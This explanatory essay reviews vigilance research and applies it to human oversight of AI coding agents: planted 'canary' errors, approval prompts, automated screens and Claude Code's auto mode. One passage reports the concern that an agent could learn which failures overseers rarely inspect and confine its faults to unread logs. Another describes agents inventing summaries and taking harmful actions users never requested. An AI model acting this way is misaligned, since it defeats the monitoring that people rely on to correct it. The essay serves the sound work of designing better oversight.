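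Unlike the vigilance decrement, the low-prevalence effect doesn't depend on a long watch. A controller who has learned that her software is almost always right may be inclined to dismiss a fault even at the start of a shift.

Her inclination is partly reasonable. Suppose an oddity is three times as common in wrong instructions as in sound ones. An instruction with that oddity would have a 75% chance of being wrong if half of all instructions were wrong, but only about a 3% chance if one in a hundred were. She would be right to let most such instructions pass if a miss and a false alarm did equal harm, but a missed conflict can kill hundreds of people.

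### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faults from non-faults from how readily they report a fault. Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures the first. Criterion, written *c*, measures the second, and a higher value means that a person needs more evidence before she reports anything. Both come from the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

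c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −1.75 for 4%.

Suppose the controller reviews 1,000 instructions, ten of which are wrong. She catches six of the ten and raises 40 false alarms. Her manager then adds planted errors, and she catches eight of the ten real ones. The table shows two ways this could happen.

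| | Before | After: only the criterion shifts | After: sensitivity improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors caught, out of 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms, out of 990 sound instructions | 40 | 122 | 40 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.45 |

In the middle column, she objects more readily but is no better at telling good instructions from bad, so she catches two more errors and raises 82 more false alarms. This is still worthwhile if missing an error does more harm than 41 false alarms. That is probably true when the error could cause a collision, unless the false alarms make pilots or colleagues stop taking her objections seriously.

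Rarity seems to affect mainly the criterion, which is how willing people are to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report them by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Usable data were also available for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

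Feedback after every case made the shift larger, probably because it mostly confirmed that nothing was there. Supervisors rarely get such feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate their problem. In some tasks where people sort one item at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people widen their idea of what counts as a target. Designers of planted cases should therefore be careful about feedback, because faults will seem common to a controller who hears only about the planted errors, but she will learn how rare they are if she also hears that she was right about every sound instruction.

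### Adding targets in the laboratory

Wolfe's team tried seven remedies in 2007, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback increased detection. The bursts also increased false alarms.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people examined 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and received no feedback on them. The experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets and all with feedback. People then did not miss a larger share of the targets among the 1,000 images than in the bursts, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell images with targets from those without, was about the same as without bursts.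 Later studies of newly trained airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cell samples for signs of cancer, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. But the effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images, so an airport would have to keep repeating them.

Chen and Howe tried spreading planted targets throughout the work instead. They hoped to improve on the Australian practice of having two radiologists read each breast scan. Their participants, mostly students, searched images for faint discs that imitated tumours. In one condition, 4% of the images contained a target, two people examined each image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person examined each image, and planted targets raised the share of images with targets to 44%. Participants knew that targets had been planted and why.

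Participants found more of the real targets in the second condition, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity didn't improve. An earlier version with easier targets, letters on a noisy background, gave weak evidence of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planted cases, because they also removed one reader and changed the rule for confirming a suspected tumour. It still suggests that people can shift their criterion for reporting a target even when they know that most of the targets are fake.

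Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In four experiments, they scattered planted targets, called probes, among ordinary searches for a letter. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls. Each did 250 searches with nothing added and another 250 with 50 extra searches. For 50 students, the extra searches were probes scattered among the rest. The other 52 did the extra searches in a single burst halfway through, and only half of those searches contained a target. Students found more of the real targets with either method, the two worked about equally well, and false alarms stayed at around 1%.

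The second experiment tested whether the benefit spreads to other kinds of target. Participants looked for a T or an O, and Becker and colleagues varied how many of the probes contained each. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the better participants became at detecting real examples of it. When every probe contained a T, participants became no better at finding an O, and vice versa.

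In the third experiment, participants found 75.6% of real targets with probes and 68.0% without them. Eye tracking showed that, with probes, they looked first at items that resembled the letter they saw most often in the probes, but did not inspect more of each display. In the fourth experiment, probes helped even when participants got no feedback on them. Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making a particular target seem more common.

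The researchers interpret the steady false alarm rate as a sign that sensitivity improved, but false alarms were too rare for them to calculate *d′*. If 1% of the displays without targets had produced false alarms before, a shift in criterion alone large enough to explain the third experiment's results would have raised that to about 1.8%. That is only one more false alarm per participant, which might go undetected in a sample of 32. The eye movements are better evidence that something other than willingness to report had changed.

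Two failed remedies are relevant to other kinds of monitoring check. Becker and colleagues used a live eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they hadn't yet looked at, and report that this did not make their searches more thorough. In another study, filming people while they searched improved detection in general but did not reduce the extra misses that occurred when targets were rare. Watching a supervisor's eyes may therefore keep her working without making her expect a fault.

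All of these searches used images that stayed on the screen until the person moved on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments used brief signals instead. An air traffic controller's job falls in between, since a conflict stays visible for minutes but keeps changing. Reviewing a document written by an AI agent is much closer to searching a scan.

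### Fake guns in real bags

Airports have planted fake threats in baggage X-rays for years, using software called threat image projection. As a passenger's bag goes through the machine, the software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the picture of the bag. A screener who reports the threat learns at once that it was fake. The software also calculates the share of fake threats that each screener catches.

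Many countries require the system. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who score below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they resume work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The United States also sends screeners for extra training if their monthly score is too low.

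The frequency of fake threats, or probes, can be adjusted, and Becker and colleagues list it among the choices that could affect detection. They also note that the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily learn what airports have tried. Frequency matters because probes seem to work by making threats feel common. In their second experiment, one search in four was a probe. A screener who sees one probe in 50 bags gets a much weaker impression of danger, and may see any particular kind of bomb only a few times a year.

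Planting more fakes would take more of a screener's time. If she examines 200 bags an hour and each fake takes her ten seconds, one fake in every 50 bags would take 40 seconds an hour. One in every four would take more than eight minutes and lengthen the queue.

The best field evidence is favourable but thin. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and others, who found that threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt new equipment early may differ in training, staffing or management. Real bombs are also too rare to measure how often screeners miss them, so researchers have to rely on tests. If the tests use the system's own fake threats, better scores could show only that screeners have got better at finding fakes.

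Riz à Porta and colleagues studied how recognisable the fakes are. They took 600 images from an airport where screeners caught 88% of fake threats on average, and had 51 of its screeners rate them. After correcting for the extra misses they had included, they estimated that 34% of the fakes looked unrealistic. Some contained an artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common for loose items in trays (65%) than for bags and suitcases (8%).

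A screener who learns to spot bad image editing will score well without getting better at finding bombs. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the system is still useful, but that its scores probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. The overstatement might be modest. If screeners caught 98% of the unrealistic fakes, they would have to catch about 83% of the others to average 88%. That calculation corrects only for the flaws that screeners noticed, and a real attacker would also choose a hiding place carefully.

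Screeners with higher scores also do better on a certification test, which supports using the scores to compare people. But both tests use images of known threats, so neither measures how a screener would handle an unfamiliar one.

Undercover tests, in which officials carry real objects through the checkpoint, avoid the problem of artefacts. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives a miss rate of up to 95% for US baggage screeners, a figure that comes from undercover tests in 2015. Officers failed 67 of 70 tests, but some tests involved searching the body rather than bags. The results therefore don't show that projected threats failed to help, but they do show that a good score on planted images guarantees little about a whole checkpoint.

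A government could settle much of this by randomly assigning airports high or low rates of fake threats for a year, then comparing their results on undercover tests that use only bags. It would also have to count how many harmless bags screeners stopped, because catching more threats while searching many more bags would suggest that screeners had become more willing to stop a bag, not better at spotting threats.

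### Meeting failures in training

Supervisors can also meet planted faults in training, where nobody can act on them by mistake. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). Twenty-four people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, some saw the software make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could.

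The researchers then recorded how much people looked up of the information needed to confirm each diagnosis. Those who had experienced failures checked significantly more of it, though still not all. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. The experiment measured what people looked up before they acted, so a change in willingness to object can't alone explain the extra checking.

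The result fits the Swedish test-track study, in which many drivers still expected the car to cope after classroom warnings about its limits. It also fits the idea from Parasuraman and colleagues' complacency experiments that people settle early into a way of treating a machine. If they do, failures in the first hour should matter more than the same failures later.

A laboratory experiment with twenty-four people can't show how long the lesson lasts. A controller who meets three failures in training and then sees none for six months has a lot of evidence that the software is reliable. Occasional planted cases at work might help the lesson last. An early failure can also have drawbacks. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment who met one trusted the software less and found the situation questions more annoying.

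### Known errors in an AI agent's work

In their proposal for overseeing AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors canaries. They treat a missed canary as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgement has got worse, and so as a reason for a break, other work or retraining. Canaries have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice their own tiredness. The two studies cited in support examine how well threat image projection measures screeners' performance, so they give little reason to expect that canaries will help reviewers catch more real errors.

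Lapses are also hard to measure. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of errors and sees five planted ones a day. If missing two or more triggers a response, she will trigger it by bad luck on about one day in four, while a reviewer whose detection has fallen to 50% will trigger it on about four days in five. That is accurate enough for ordering a break, since an unnecessary break does little harm, but it would be unfair as grounds for retraining or discipline, which should rest on something like a month of results. With 100 planted errors, luck would typically move the first reviewer's score by only about 4 percentage points, but those results would arrive too late to respond to a single afternoon when she was too tired to read.

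Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Becker and colleagues found no benefit for a target that never appeared in the probes, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent may fail. Reviewers who see only planted spelling mistakes and wrong dates may get better at finding those without getting better at noticing that an agent has deleted a file. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples could teach people to look for a whole category, such as weapons. An equivalent category for agents would be "actions outside the task".

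Shortcuts that reviewers are known to take are a good starting point for designing planted cases. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to assume an agent's code is correct if it passes its tests. A planted bug that passes the tests would show whether a reviewer relies on that assumption. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest canaries for the agent itself, such as asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file. If the agent invents a summary, the deployer can show reviewers a realistic error without having to write one.

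A more serious objection is that somebody might act on a planted error. At an airport, the machine can reveal the fake before the bag leaves the belt, but a false figure in an agent's report could reach a customer or be used by another agent before anyone removes it. Deployers could hold back approved work until software has replaced every planted error with the correct version. That is practical for a finished document but much harder for an agent that takes hundreds of steps in sequence, because each later step may depend on the planted one.

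Planted errors could also distort how much reviewers trust the agent. If an agent makes one serious error in 1,000 actions and the deployer plants 20 more, a reviewer who catches them all will think the agent makes serious errors 21 times as often as it does. More than 95% of the errors she finds will be fake, so she may treat a real one as another test and report it without urgency. Telling her promptly which errors were planted would correct her view of the agent, but it would also remind her how rare real errors are. Some reviewers may also resent the deception, though it may be unnecessary, since Chen and Howe's participants shifted their criterion for reporting targets when they knew about the planted ones in advance.

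Employers may use the results to judge staff, as airports already do openly. A screener's score can decide whether she is allowed to keep working, which gives her a strong motive to find fakes by the quickest method, including learning what fakes look like. A deployer who used the results only to schedule breaks, then deleted them, would weaken that motive but lose the longer record needed to identify reviewers who should be retrained.

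Agents pose a problem that luggage doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent could learn which failures its overseer is unlikely to inspect and confine its problems to those. Reviewers would then score very well on canaries planted in the summary that everyone reads, while missing real faults in the logs. Deployers could plant some errors in logs and files that reviewers seldom open, but a reviewer would need much longer to find each one, leaving less time for her other reviews.

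## Whether supervisors of AI agents examine what they approve

An AI coding agent is a program built on a language model that runs commands and edits files on a developer's computer until it treats the task as finished. Approval prompts pause it before certain steps so that a supervisor can allow or refuse them. These prompts present real decisions before they take effect, unlike button presses or planted errors, so they can prevent harm directly, but only if the supervisor examines the request.

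### Reading commands instead of watching traffic

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally needed approval for every file it wrote and every shell command it ran, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Shell commands are typed instructions to the operating system, and they can do anything from listing files to erasing them. The developer sees the text of the command and can allow it, refuse it or tell the agent not to ask again.

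The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 incident reports the paper examines, 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. In another 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. Incident reports leave out the occasions when a prompt prevented damage, so they can't show whether prompts work overall.

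An air traffic controller can see two aircraft converging, but a developer supervising an agent has to work out a command's effect from its wording, and the agent produces text much faster than she can read it. Aircraft keep moving while the controller decides, but the agent waits at a prompt for as long as the developer likes. Her hurry comes from wanting the result. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, an agent's user is usually also its overseer, so the person who should be looking for reasons to refuse also wants the task finished. Impatience may explain many careless approvals better than the vigilance decrement does.

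*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. That may be sensible for some types, such as reading harmless files. But reviewing the code later can't make up for carelessly approving an action such as reading a file of passwords, which may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users encounter more incidents and more approval prompts.

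### Why a 97% approval rate is ambiguous

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The two figures may cover different users and commands, so the rise isn't good evidence that people became less careful.

Many users no longer see most permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users' rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

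Anthropic thinks that an approval rate of 97% suggests many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most of the commands were probably safe. A careful supervisor and a careless one can easily have the same rate. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful:

| | Careful supervisor | Careless supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, out of 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 990 | 21 | 30 |
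| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A supervisor's approval rate is informative only when somebody knows how many of the requests were harmful. If 5% were harmful and she approved 97% of all requests, she must have approved at least two of every five harmful ones. An employer could find out what she misses by planting harmful requests, or by having an expert judge a random sample of the requests she reviewed without seeing her decisions. Her response times would also help.

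Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They may have rejected them only because they preferred a different approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous step in a plan they liked.

Changes in approval over time are also ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a project's shared code) on GitHub during about seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the first half of the year, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

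Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, partly because the reviewers who came to approve more also commented less. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers mostly comment on things they want changed. The code may have improved, since all four of the main agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure its quality directly. They found, however, that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence that better code is not the whole explanation.

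### One dangerous command among many

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned avoids the ambiguity, because the experimenters knew which request was harmful. A research company had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew the company was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

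Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated screen, a separate model that checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The screen blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the drop may reflect differences between people. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands. Fatigue can't account for most of those early approvals, and reducing the number of prompts would probably not have prevented them.

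The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might catch more dangerous commands when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make the screen the default. The post gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so readers can't tell how well the testers separated dangerous commands from safe ones. Still, such a low detection rate suggests that people don't routinely read what they approve.

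Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated screen. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and the sessions were not a random sample.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

Reading a request may not be enough to find what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without checking properly. Some had done so deliberately to save effort on unimportant tasks. Others realised they hadn't checked properly only when something went wrong. One began checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

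The researchers then had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks, the agent's code was correct. On two others, it had a visible failure, which made an automatic test fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. On the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the test didn't catch. In one of these, the code failed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and that a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

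Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result (39%). When they left a silent defect in place, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. The trouble was rarely a complete failure to check, as the progress of their reviews shows:

| Stage reached on tasks with a silent defect | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
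|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it, by any route | 10 | 18 |

Many participants made generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its own work. A useful check of the billing code would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

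After the first round, participants saw which of their first three solutions had failed. Like feedback on planted errors, this may have given them a reason to expect more errors. Practice could also explain the improvement, since no group did the second round without seeing its first-round results.

A visible failure may have a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects on tasks that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers call this finding suggestive because the second group had only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty.

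Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for outward signs of good oversight. The clearest was task time, which averaged 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. In a model that accounted for repeated tasks by the same person, longer times went with higher odds of fixing the defect (odds ratio 5.32, interval 2.50 to 11.35). Participants who fixed it also spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62% against 43%, a difference of 1.29 standard deviations. These figures probably exaggerate how well slow, quiet reading indicates good oversight, because fixing a defect after finding it also lengthens the task.

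People's ratings of their own thoroughness were modestly useful, averaging 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it (effect size *r* = 0.27). Neither eye movements recorded by smart glasses nor heart and breathing measurements from a watch reliably distinguished catches from misses. A gaze check would therefore have been little help in identifying who was really examining the code.

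Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Skill correlated moderately with fixing defects (0.34), while experience with agents made no detectable difference. A prompt can't give beginners the knowledge they need to judge code they couldn't have written.

### Reviewing the record afterwards

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely followed the agent's steps as it worked. Most divided large tasks into small ones that the agent could finish quickly, so there was little to watch. Not following the steps may be riskier with agents that now run for hours.

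The developers' reviews also relied on shortcuts. Many judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming it had followed the plan. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything. One developer did read every line, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know what the code did. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

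Supervisors who trust passing tests can miss silent defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar risk in trusting a plan, based on three studies of 12 people each. Participants supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays a record of its steps with screenshots.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of these, the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

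In the second study, the researchers presented finished tasks in different ways. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to sources, and 65% with a list of requirements and of the agent's assumptions. The ranking is uncertain because each display came with different tasks. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable, which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can hide a mistake in one of them.

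The third study tested a new display that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the relevant parts of the record. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original.

| | Original display | New display | Effect size (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
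| Time when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations. The gain in correct judgements was two answers out of 48. Both were right answers that participants might otherwise have rejected, since the averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They became more confident about those misses, though the interval for the increase runs from almost nothing (0.01) to very large (1.88). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The researchers added the ticks based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got one even if the agent was wrong about having met it.

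### Asking less often, or asking for more

The simplest response to careless approval is to reserve prompts for consequential actions. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a prompt, since the developer can usually undo the edits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that prompts show whether an action is recoverable and require extra confirmation if it isn't. Somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, which is difficult because an instruction to run a harmless-looking script can erase a database. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but most of the testers who approved a dangerous command did so for other reasons.

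Reviewing related actions in a batch gives the supervisor more context and fewer interruptions. She might approve a plan at the start and examine the finished code at the end. This works for changes she can reverse, but a final review comes too late to save a deleted backup. Batching also encourages the shortcuts developers already use. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study reported having to review the code again each time the agent fixes something, since a small fix may have changed other parts.

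An automated screen can check an agent's actions first, leaving people to judge the ones it flags. Anthropic reports that its earlier screen wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Because the sample was so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. At those rates, the screen would flag about 40 harmless actions and eight harmful ones. If a supervisor reviewed only those 48, about one in six of the actions she saw would be harmful, instead of one in 1,000. That should weaken the low-prevalence effect, but she would never see the two harmful actions the screen missed.

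In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user might say "clean up the PR" without meaning the agent to overwrite the project's history. Asking her what she meant would provide information the screen lacks. Claude Code instead returns most blocked actions to the agent, which looks for a safer way to proceed. It goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Returning blocked actions to the agent saves the user time but can leave her unsure what the agent is doing. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, watched the agent try another approach, and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

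In August 2026, Anthropic made this mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and it acknowledged in its earlier post that the screen may be a step backwards for someone who carefully examines every action. The experiment with paid testers suggests that few people are this careful, but those who are may be the ones working on the most important systems.

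Cognitive forcing makes each approval more demanding, for example by having people make their own decision before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos introduced it to research on AI advice in *To trust or to think* (2021), which tested such designs in an experiment with 199 people. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they simply saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason to avoid them.

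That experiment concerned advice on individual decisions, and the effect may fade when someone faces hundreds of prompts. At 30 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would also take 50 minutes, while two would take one minute. Forced reasoning therefore makes most sense after screening has removed the routine requests.

The wording of the prompt also matters. "Are you sure?" invites the kind of generic check that failed in *Looks Fine to Me*. A prompt could instead ask the supervisor to name a requirement that the tests don't cover, then test it before approving. To see whether this works, researchers could randomly assign developers to ordinary prompts, fewer prompts, or fewer prompts that make this request, and compare how many harmful actions and silent defects each group catches over several weeks.

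### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. The rule would usually not cover an ordinary coding agent.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

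These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 concerns what the system enables a person to do, and sets no minimum share of errors that she must catch. A button for refusing an action lets her intervene, but she may still be unable to notice an anomaly. A provider could test this before launch by measuring how many known harmful actions its users refuse.

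## Whether active work does better than checks

A supervisor who answers approval prompts, chimes or questions still does none of the work herself. Some researchers think this is why checks so often disappoint. They blame lapses on a badly designed job, and would give supervisors a share of the work instead of asking them to watch passively.

### A job that people do badly

The psychologist Peter Hancock has called the vigilance decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. Designers build displays on which almost nothing happens for hours, tell someone to watch them, and then describe the decline in attention as a human weakness. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) applies a similar idea to automation. When software takes over a task completely, the person still has to monitor it, so automation has replaced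 a job the person could do with one that people do poorly. Adding a button to press every few minutes leaves the monitoring job unchanged and gives the person a second artificial task.

Benjamin Sharpe and Ian Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible. People's sensitivity to what they see rises and falls several times a second. The brain networks behind mind-wandering also serve memory and problem-solving, so people can't do without them. Goals fade unless people refresh them, and refreshing them briefly draws attention away from the task. Training, meditation and drugs make lapses rarer but don't end them. Sharpe and Tyndall's *Designing for human attention* concludes that designers should aim for systems in which "imperfect attention is sufficient".

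The impossibility of unbroken attention matters less than it sounds, because a dip that lasts a fraction of a second does no harm if a conflict between two aircraft stays visible for four minutes. Lapses of a minute or more are dangerous, but the argument doesn't rule out that checks could shorten them. Sharpe's research on lifeguards is more relevant, because it found that they became significantly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes, whatever their experience. But controllers who guide aircraft by hand have lapses too, because their brains have the same limits as those of controllers who watch. The case for active work therefore depends on evidence that people who do some of the work catch more failures.

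### Ten minutes of manual control

The best-known evidence comes from a follow-up to the complacency experiments. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, had people track a target and manage fuel by hand while software monitored the engines, over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. People in another group did so only if they had been detecting too few failures. In the control groups, the software monitored the engines throughout.

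During the first 40 minutes with automation, all the groups detected few of the failures. In the 40 minutes after the manual period, both adaptive groups detected significantly more. A benefit that outlasts the intervention is unusual in this field. The manual period also took only ten of the 90 minutes, or 11%, while the situation questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment could take up to 30%.

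The reason the manual period helped is less clear. People may have rebuilt their understanding of the engines by working with them, as supporters of active work would expect. They may also have just seen more faults. In one of the earlier complacency experiments, the more reliable software left people to handle only two of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. At that rate, someone working by hand for ten minutes would deal with eight times as many faults. Short bursts of frequent targets also improve detection in visual search, so planting faults while the automation stayed on might have worked just as well. An experiment could settle this by comparing a group that works by hand with groups given ten minutes of planted faults or ten minutes of rest.

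The distinction matters outside the laboratory. If frequent faults produced the benefit, ten minutes of manual control would do little for a supervisor whose equipment fails once a year, because she would probably see no faults in that time.

Managers would also struggle to copy the version that depended on each person's performance. The experimenters knew how many failures each person had missed, but an employer would have to plant failures to find out, so this form of active work needs a monitoring check to trigger it. Scheduling the active work at fixed times also improved detection, without needing a check.

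### Keeping part of a task

In *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a report on US Navy research, Morrison (1993) distinguishes taking back a whole task from partitioning, in which software does some parts of a task and the person keeps the rest.

Hancock tested partitioning with 12 pilots in a flight simulator. They followed a flight path by hand, corrected lights and gauges that went wrong, and attacked targets on the ground. With full automation, the computer found and identified each target, then chose and released a weapon. With partial automation, the computer did everything except release the weapon, and the pilot had to check that the target and weapon were right before firing.

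In Hancock's experiment, pilots responded faster to the lights and gauges with partial automation than with full automation, although partial automation gave them slightly more to do. Hancock had predicted that full automation would leave them the most attention for their other tasks. He had also told them that, after the fully automated trial, he would ask how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, and keeping count may have slowed their responses. The experiment therefore compares two ways of keeping a pilot involved, making a real decision and preparing for an announced question, and the question seems to have interfered more. Each automated trial lasted only six minutes, so the result is weak evidence about long watches.

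Some cars let drivers share the steering with the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The Ford and Nissan systems keep helping when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stop steering. A Tesla driver then has to switch the system back on.

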